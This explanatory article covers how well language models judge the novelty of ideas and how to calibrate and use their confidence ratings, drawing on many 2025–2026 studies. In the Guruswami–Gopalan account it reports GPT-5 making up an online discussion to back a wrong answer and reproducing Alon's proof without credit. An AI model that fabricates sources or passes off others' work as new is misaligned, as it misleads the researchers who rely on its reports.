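|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The model calls them novel | 285 | 420 | 40% |
| The search also finds nothing | 285 | 84 | 77% |

The model's verdict raises the chance that an idea is new from 30% to 285 / 705, or 40%. The search then raises it to 285 / 369, or 77%. If the search were equally good at exposing all 700 old ideas, using it alone would leave 300 new ideas and 140 old ones, a 68% chance that an idea is new.

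A "not novel" rating is much more informative, but a model that calls everything novel never gives one. This model gives it to only 15 new ideas and 280 old ones, so an idea rated "not novel" has a 5% chance of being new.

The results also depend on the share of new ideas at the start. If only 5% were new instead of 30%, an idea that passed both steps would have a 29% chance of being new, not 77%. To raise that chance to 95% with the original 30% share, the search would have to catch about 96% of the old ideas that the model missed.

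### Old results that looked new

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of code needs to exclude a family of patterns, a question they had wondered about for years. The simple upper bound was n, the size of the problem. GPT-5 first insisted that n was the answer and made up an online discussion to support it. When they challenged it, it proved that at least n/2 checks were necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needed only n/2, which settled the question.

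They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced the proof without citing him. But when somebody asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the right answer and named Alon's paper. So the lack of any mention of earlier work in the first session was misleading, and asking directly about the literature might have led them to Alon's paper sooner.

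A better-known episode involves a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to search the internet for solutions to problems that the site listed as open. According to their account in the same collection, it found published solutions to ten. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil's post has since disappeared. GPT-5 had done what Sawhney and Sellke asked, and the mistake was to read "open" as "unsolved". In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom said that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

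Sawhney and Sellke explain why mathematicians had missed these solutions. One paper proved a more general result in different vocabulary and didn't mention Erdős or his problem. Another solved a problem in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. A search using the wording of either problem would probably have missed the paper that solved it.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that produces its own proofs, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Thirteen of its answers correctly addressed the problem Erdős had intended. In five of these, Aletheia had found an existing solution. In three, it had produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. The remaining five seemed new.

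That last number was originally nine. It fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, who found no fault with the mathematics but helped identify results that weren't new. One rediscovered result was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Another was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that it answered a question posed by Erdős. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and say that searching for precedents was harder than checking the proofs. Checking a proof by computer doesn't help establish novelty, because it shows only that the result is correct.

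They also read through Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the three rediscovered solutions directly from a source. This check can't rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. The model's reasoning may look the same whether a rediscovered result was new to it or recalled from its training data.

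A failed search is still evidence that an idea is new. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting searches in which models had found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports an AI solution for which an experienced volunteer searcher found no precedent, but notes that nobody can prove there isn't one. In January 2026, Tao wrote that people had since found older solutions to most of the Erdős problems previously solved with AI.

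Obscure problems are the most likely to have forgotten solutions. Specialists have studied famous problems for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely and an AI solution is much more likely to be new. Smithsonian Magazine describes such a result from OpenAI, on an Erdős problem that mathematicians had puzzled over for 80 years. An idea about glovers' guilds is more like an obscure problem.

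### Model judges compared with experts

Mathematicians can agree on when two results are the same, but in most fields, researchers test novelty ratings against the opinions of experts. The largest such test is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle that each one addressed, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints each rated five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

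Three model judges used the same scale from 1 to 9, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. When model judges instead chose between two hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, they picked the scientist's preference 53 to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their choices also shifted when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

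Two of the judges also rated the scientists' own hypotheses, and both gave the AI-written ones higher average novelty scores: 7.30 against 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1, and 6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts' ratings can neither support nor refute this preference, because the scientists rated only the AI-written hypotheses. Some of the gap could also come from training data. A judge that had trained on a preprint could reasonably rate its hypothesis as less new, and Bao and colleagues couldn't fully rule this out.

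In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used a model to reconstruct the research questions behind well-cited computer science papers. They also gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work that each paper built on and had it write five questions of its own. For 50 randomly chosen cases, two experts and two model judges decided whether the best of these or the paper's question was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question was GPT-5.5's.

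| | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the background papers. The study was small, with fifty cases and two experts, and an expert might have recognised the question behind a well-known paper. But the difference between 8% and 78% is far too large to be explained by chance in which cases were chosen.

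*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes an earlier blind study in which more than 100 language-processing researchers rated AI ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas in a follow-up, the AI ones scored significantly lower. An idea can therefore look new to people as well as models when they have only a short description of it.

### Supplying the earlier work

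Judges may do badly because they can't recall the relevant papers. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) removes much of that difficulty. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each idea comes with the titles and abstracts of about 25 earlier works cited by the paper it came from. The correct answer is the reviewers' average novelty score, converted to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

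Seven models scored the 277 test ideas. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had scored 1, and most of the models' scores were 3 or 4. GPT-5 and o3 had the lowest average error, 0.93 points. Always answering 3 would have given an average error of 0.86.

That comparison is a little unfair, since a constant answer of 3 is never more than two points off. The benchmark's main measure, macro-F1, gives each of the five scores equal weight and rewards a model for telling them apart. GPT-5 got 17.2 out of 100, while always answering 3 would get 9.6, so its scores contained some information. But supplying the papers didn't make the models good at rating novelty.

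The models' written explanations were much better than their scores. Another model judged that GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also reports a systematic mismatch between models' reasons and their verdicts. For the leather-price idea, a list of similar studies would therefore probably be more useful than the score of 9 out of 10, if the studies are real.

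### What changes the verdict

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested whether newer judges are at least consistent. They collected ICLR 2026 papers that were in the top tenth of their area and that most reviewers had praised as original and none had called unoriginal. They paired these papers with low-rated papers that reviewers had called unoriginal and, in a second set, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt. Six Claude and GPT models acted as judges.

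In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another version, they changed one sentence to leave out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. Leaving out the reviewers caused the largest change. On pairs of human and AI ideas, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the result shows that GPT-5.4's verdicts are unstable even if some of the labels are wrong.

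Differences in writing style don't explain this, because some prompt changes still altered more than two-thirds of the verdicts when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in the same format. The prompts also affected each judge differently. On pairs of human papers, leaving out the reviewers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7, so a test on human papers would have made GPT-5.4 look like the more stable judge.

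More reasoning and access to earlier work made less difference. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered judges' scores by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. Giving judges five related abstracts raised some judges' scores by at most 16 points and didn't help others. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches still scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the simpler setup.

The researchers looked at ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge received two papers that each contained half of an idea, and dismissed the combination as obvious. In another, it had correctly called an idea a mix of known parts, but changed its verdict to novel because the five papers it received didn't contain that mix. A poor search can therefore be worse than no search if the judge treats the results as the whole literature.

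Vague ideas are especially likely to pass a novelty check. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that searched for earlier work on each claim of novelty. It found competing work for the specific claims in real papers, but several claims in AI rewrites went unchallenged because they were too general to match anything. For example, a search could find earlier work that matches "leather prices from glovers' fines" but not "a new perspective on guild economics."

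Claude Opus 4.6 did well when it judged one idea at a time, with a macro-F1 of 89 out of 100 on the mix of human and AI ideas and 81 on human papers alone. But the ideas came from opposite extremes of novelty, and the ones people most need help judging are usually in between.

### What can count as the truth

A held-out test of novelty ratings needs ideas whose novelty is already known. Reviewer agreement is the easiest evidence to collect in large amounts, and both ICLR studies rely on it. It measures whether informed people found an idea new at the time. Reviewers can all be unaware of an obscure dissertation that already contains the idea, so their agreement doesn't establish that the idea is new to the world.

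Finding an earlier paper with the same idea is much stronger evidence than a rating, because anyone can compare the two. But it can only prove that an idea is old. Ideas with no known precedent are only provisionally new, and four of Aletheia's nine seemingly new solutions were later relabeled.

Testers can also take the main idea of a well-cited paper from before the judge's training cutoff, rewrite it in new words, and ask the judge whether it is novel. The judge should recognize the idea, so any "novel" verdict is a mistake. These copied ideas catch failures to recognize known work, whereas foils catch false claims of familiarity. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a related test in which researchers add the paper being rated to the pool of earlier work and check whether its novelty score falls.

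Copied ideas can also provide the numbers for the calculation above. The person with the leather-price idea could rewrite 50 ideas from older history papers and 50 from papers published after the model's release. If the model rates 30 of the older ideas as novel, its error rate on them is 60%, give or take about 14 points. The newer papers show how often it rates new ideas as novel, although a few of those ideas may have unknown precedents. Any search has to exclude work published after each paper's submission, or it will find the paper itself. The same person should rewrite both sets so that the style doesn't reveal which ideas are recent.

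This test probably understates the error rate for real ideas, because well-cited papers are easier to recall than obscure ones and a complete copy is easier to recognise than a partial overlap. It also can't measure what share of ideas are new in the first place. To estimate that, a specialist would have to take a random sample of the ideas the person wants to rate and search thoroughly for earlier versions of each.

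### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree about novelty, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Bao and colleagues compared reviewers' ratings of 26,731 conference submissions and found that, given two papers, two reviewers preferred the same one 61% of the time. The reviewers were rating each paper as a whole, not just its novelty. Schopf and Färber dropped 45% of their papers because the reviewers' novelty scores were too far apart, so RINoBench contains only cases where the reviewers roughly agreed.

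This disagreement limits how well any judge can score. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the truly better paper with probability p. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61,

which gives p = 0.73. Even a perfect judge would match a given reviewer only 73% of the time. If the scientists' ratings of hypotheses are about as noisy, the model judges' 53 to 61% should be compared with 73%, not 100%. A judge at 61% would be about as good as one reviewer, while a judge at 53% would be little better than guessing. There was room for improvement, since a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% on novelty in biology.

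The two experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed in 60% of cases, while experts and model judges agreed in 22 to 40%. Much of that difference comes from the judges' overall preferences, since a judge who nearly always prefers the human question will rarely agree with one who nearly always prefers the AI question. The last column shows how often each pair would agree if both judges kept their overall preferences but distributed their choices randomly across cases.

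| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% | 32% |

The experts agreed 11 percentage points more often than chance, but with only 50 cases, that difference could be luck. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts can tell which questions are less obvious. It is much stronger evidence that models lean towards AI-written questions, because both experts leaned the other way.

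Disagreement also matters less for extreme cases. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a computer science professor 30 pairs of ideas, each pairing a highly rated human idea with an AI one, without revealing which was which. Their strongest judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor, who took about five hours, chose the human idea every time.

Some disagreements are about how different an idea has to be to count as new, and a search can't settle those. But whether someone has already used glovers' fines to estimate leather prices is a question of fact, so two historians who disagree about it can check the relevant dissertation.

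## Correcting, replacing and reusing a rating

After seeing the scores, the person with the thousand topics can keep the ratings if they separate strong topics from weak ones and match the measured accuracy. If the ratings separate topics well but don't match that accuracy, they only need correcting. If they separate topics poorly, they need replacing. If no practical replacement beats treating every topic alike, it's better to ignore the ratings and look up everything.

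### Correcting the 200 answers

Recalibration replaces each stated rating with the accuracy measured for that rating. The table does this for the 200-answer example.

| Stated | Corrected | Answers | Squared errors, stated | Squared errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 120 | 27.3 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 50 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 30 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| All | | 200 | 49.7 | 41.7 |

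Dividing the totals by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.2485 before the correction and 0.2085 after it. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap at every level. Always saying 66% would score 0.2244, which is better than the original ratings but worse than the corrected ones. AUROC stays at 0.64 because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers.

The new score is too optimistic because the correction was tested on the same answers used to make it. The correction guarantees an ECE of zero on those answers. If the model had said 85% only once and been wrong, the correction would turn every future 85% into 0%. Even the 40% comes from only 30 answers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. On new questions of the same kind, the expected Brier score is about 0.215, and probably a little worse because the 200 questions cover only ten topics. The person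 should therefore confirm the correction on the final test.

Zhao and colleagues show how badly this can go. They fitted four standard corrections to half of a model's stated ratings and scored them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of exam questions, replacing ratings bin by bin raised the ECE from 0.18 to 0.23. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03. This method fits a smooth curve,

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b,

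where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It has only two numbers to fit, so a rating that occurs once can't do much damage. For the 200 answers, it would give about 76%, 57% and 43%.

Grading mistakes also affect the correction, because a right answer marked wrong makes the model look overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked every trivia answer that automatic matching had marked wrong for two models. Seven were right, including one that gave a surname where the answer key had the full name.

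A familiarity rating can be corrected the same way, by replacing it with the model's accuracy on topics with similar ratings. If the model answers 65% of questions correctly on topics it rated 7 or 8, a 7 becomes 65%. That is an average over the tested topics in the band, and the model's accuracy on glovers' guilds could be well below it.

### Ratings that a correction can't rescue

Small models often give nearly everything a top rating. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every case, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

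Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Platt scaling, fitted on 200 separate questions, lowered the model's ECE from 0.69 to 0.03. But its AUROC was 0.52, so a user can learn from the corrected ratings only that almost any answer has about a one in four chance of being right. Shen proves that a correction that keeps the order of the ratings can't change which sets of answers a cut-off can select.

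Shen also looked for cut-offs that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of the answers above them were wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a cut-off, and none did when the limit was 10%. Sample size is part of the reason. Even with a single cut-off fixed in advance, the 10% guarantee allows at most 12 errors (6%) in 200 checked answers. For articles that must be 95% accurate, the person would need to check at least 59 independently chosen statements and find no errors.

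### From a probability to a decision

An answer with probability p of being right costs, on average, (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Handing the question to a person costs that person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the resulting rule, which is to hand over whenever

p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error).

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 5, so the break-even point is 80%.

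Searching is a third option. Suppose an error costs $20, asking a person costs $6 and always gives the right answer, and a search costs $2 and fixes 60% of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected cost per question in dollars is 20 × (1 − p) for using the answer, 2 + 8 × (1 − p) for searching, and 6 for asking a person. Using the answer is cheapest when p is above 83%, searching when p is between 50% and 83%, and asking a person when p is below 50%.

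| Corrected rating | Answers | Use the answer | Search | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 120 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| 60% | 50 | $8.00 | $5.20 | $6.00 |
| 40% | 30 | $12.00 | $6.80 | $6.00 |

With the corrected ratings, the person would search for the first 170 answers and pass on the other 30, at a total cost of $920. With the stated ratings, the person would trust every answer rated 95% and search for the rest, at a total cost of $1,064, so the correction saves $144. But searching for every answer without looking at the ratings costs $944, so using the corrected ratings saves only $24 compared with ignoring ratings altogether. Even that saving disappears if the true accuracy in the lowest group is 50% instead of 40%.

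Letting the model make this decision itself is risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or refer it to a human. By their estimate, GPT-5-mini would refer half the cases to a human when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano would do so at 91%. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review and let it reason for longer, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 65% to 87%, whereas applying the formula directly would get all of them right.

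### Quizzes, repeated answers and probes

If the ratings separate topics poorly, what to replace them with depends on how much access the person has to the model and how much work each topic justifies.

| Predictor | What it requires | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | Any chat model | One short reply per topic | Often nearly constant |
| Topic quiz | Any chat model and an answer key | Several questions to write and grade per topic | Covers few facts |
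| Agreement among answers | Any chat model | Several answers per question | Misses repeated mistakes |
| Probe | The model's weights | Many graded questions at first, then very little | Has to be fitted to each model |

A quiz measures the target directly, but a short one is noisy. Suppose the model's accuracy on topics it rates 7 or 8 averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across topics, and it gets two of five questions about glovers' guilds right. The best weighted average of the quiz score and the 65% weights them about equally and gives an estimate of 52% for the guilds. If the model had got 8 of 20 right, the quiz would get about four-fifths of the weight and the estimate would be 45%.

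Grading five questions on each of a thousand topics would take about 28 hours at 20 seconds per question, and writing them would take much longer. A quiz therefore makes most sense for topics near the cut-off, where a few questions can change the decision.

Confidence can be estimated without an answer key by measuring how much a model's repeated answers agree. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), tests the assumption behind this, that a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong one does. They collected 30 answers per question and measured how many words the answers shared. The assumption held on average in all eight datasets. As a confidence score, similarity had an AUROC of 0.85 for questions about a supplied passage, 0.80 for trivia and 0.76 for database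 queries. The AUROCs for token probabilities were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. The pattern was weaker in a model fine-tuned for database queries, perhaps because its mistakes varied less.

These models are old, and Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ranking with newer ones. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash, while agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77. Three answers allow only four levels of agreement, so there were many ties. The two models made only 17 mistakes in total, and all three further answers repeated the mistake in six of those cases.

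*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 15 extra answers per question to study such mistakes. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer mistakes that varied between answers, but about as many that stayed the same. A measure based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying mistakes and 0.36 to 0.54 for the constant ones. The low scores for constant mistakes are almost inevitable, because the researchers selected those mistakes for being constant. But probes also did worse on them, which the selection doesn't explain so easily.

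A second model can help here. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the mistakes that Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating. Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding the activations of another model that had read the same answer. Someone without access to the weights could try asking a model from a different developer the same question.

Probes take little compute to run once fitted. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* to predict how often a model would solve a maths problem over many attempts. For three open models, the probes' mean squared errors were between 0.02 and 0.05, about the same as those from grading a single attempt. Brzezinka found that the familiarity probe described earlier still helped predict mistakes after accounting for page views and the type of entity. But methods that examined the finished answer predicted mistakes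 better on average.

### The sports-league experiment

In a 2026 online post, an engineering manager who isn't an AI researcher described a procedure that combines a quiz with repeated answers. It used 640 questions, eight sports leagues and four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast.

Half of the questions were about a league's total playing time, in hours, in the season ending in 2023. The leagues ranged from the American NFL to Finnish women's basketball. With search on, each model answered five times per league in separate sessions, then repeated the whole set. Accuracy was one minus the relative error, and stability was one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. The other half of the questions, the quiz, were about the winning score in each league's final game in five years, and the models answered them with search off.

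Each set of five playing-time answers gave one point on a graph, for 64 points in all. Average stated confidence had an R-squared of 0.02 with average accuracy, so a straight line explained 2% of the variation. Stability had an R-squared of 0.94 with average accuracy, which rose to 0.995 when the author removed the points where a model had declined to answer the quiz question, leaving 52.

The figures 0.02 and 0.995 come from different sets of points. On the same 64 points, the figures are 0.02 and 0.94, which are still far apart. But part of the link between stability and accuracy is arithmetic. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low. Average accuracy is then 94% and stability is about 86%. If the fifth answer is only 15% too low, the figures are 97% and 93%. Sets of five answers with one stray therefore fall close to a straight line regardless of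 the model's knowledge. Most sets probably came close to this pattern, since 93% of the individual answers were within 10% of the truth.

The author developed the procedure on one half of the data and tested it on the other, where the largest prediction error was 3.6%. However, both halves used the same eight leagues and question template, so the test doesn't show whether the procedure works on other subjects. Models could search when answering the main questions, so those questions measured how well a model looks things up and calculates. That is of little use to someone who wants a model to write articles unaided.

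The quiz filter also works only for models that sometimes decline to answer. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, even about seasons beyond its training data. The filter was necessary because a model's answers can be stable but wrong. For one of the points it removed, ChatGPT-5-mini had repeatedly assumed too many games in the Finnish league. Results from Xiao and colleagues support the idea that agreement is informative, but with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85, it would still miss many mistakes. The procedure is worth trying on the thousand topics, with fresh quizzes to check it, but it is unlikely to reach an R-squared of 0.995.

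### Carrying an estimate over to new topics

Research on whether such estimates transfer goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. The training target for each trivia question was the share of the model's 30 answers that were right. They then tested the trained models on other kinds of task. The results below are for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

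| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all four tasks | Brier score, trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| Final word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |

The model trained only on trivia still separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were much less accurate than after training on arithmetic. When it had to predict the final word of a passage, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and only weakly separated the words it could predict from those it couldn't.

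The estimates did contain some information about the particular model. On questions that only one of two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text got right, each model's estimates averaged about 6 points higher for the questions it got right. The estimates also changed when the prompt included relevant text. The largest model gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance once the prompt included an article about the hall.

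Corrections fitted afterwards have the same weakness. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that about 50 graded answers were enough to substantially improve the calibration of token probabilities on maths problems. A correction fitted on easy problems also helped on hard ones, lowering one Llama model's ECE by 0.21. But a correction fitted on hard problems raised that model's ECE on easy ones by 0.19, because it lowered confidence in answers that were mostly right. Applying a Qwen model's correction to the Llama model raised its ECE on the easy problems by 0.46. Shen reused cut-offs that had kept errors below 20% on science questions, but on questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded that limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

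Even a change in formatting can make a correction less effective. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input text in capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. The correction fitted on normal text then achieved 63% of the improvement that one fitted on the capitalized text would have.

A correction for medieval guilds should therefore come from history topics, ideally ones about as obscure as the guilds.

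### Training models to state confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better ratings. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. He had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, turned the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%, and trained the model to state that target with its answer.

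His preregistered plan kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy dropping by almost 8 percentage points. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could fit the remaining examples well by always outputting 95%.

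Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia rose to 0.77. When Cacioli shuffled the same targets among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. But the repaired model gave only ratings of 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so the ratings still needed a correction. Accuracy again fell by about 8 points. On exam questions from outside the training set, AUROC reached only 0.62. Cacioli hadn't originally planned this repair and tested it on only one small model, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

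Models that reason at length have a related problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* studies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In one common version, the reward is

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 20% earns −0.04, so the model should learn to doubt its mistakes. But training can strengthen only the ratings that the model tries. Before this training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning then lowered the ECE of one of them, Qwen3-8B, but didn't raise its AUROC. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier set and its confidence only 10%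 lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model a balanced range of ratings before reinforcement learning begins. Each example's target rating is the average of two numbers: how often the model solves the question, and a score for this answer of 100% if it is right or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. Averaged over the model's answers to that question, the target is still 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, with about the same accuracy.

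Most users can't train the models they use, but a developer's training may still affect the ratings they get. A developer that changes how it trains a model to rate its confidence can change what a 7 means without changing the model's knowledge of guilds.

### When to test again

Each new model version needs a new test, because the old correction may no longer fit and a different method may work best. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared up to 18 models that graded texts and found that the usual advice to prefer token probabilities over stated confidence no longer holds for leading models released after 2025. A newer version can also perform worse than an older one. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the newest of three Llama releases did worst at reproducing patterns in survey answers, although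 that comparison used only 14 pairs of questions.

Changes in how people use the model can affect its ratings too. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a rating, 4 to 9% of the ratings crossed an 80% cut-off. Ratings can also drift during a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that calibration error rose significantly between the first and fifth turns for two of the three models tested. The ratings therefore need another test after a new prompt, a different reasoning effort, the addition of a search tool or a move from single questions to long chats. They also need one for a new kind of topic, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

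*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of items after every change of provider, version or settings, and about every three months in long projects. The regular checks matter because a provider may change a model without announcing it. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh items each time and counting how many decisions change on the old ones. If 4 of the 30 final topics move across the cut-off after an update, 13% of the decisions have changed, and the person should look at those four topics first. The person should also grade the answers again, because a topic can keep its rating while the answers get worse. The fixed questions should stay off the internet, or a later model may learn them in training.

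If only the expense of researchers or the harm from errors changes, the person can put the new values into the formula and move the cut-off without running a new test.
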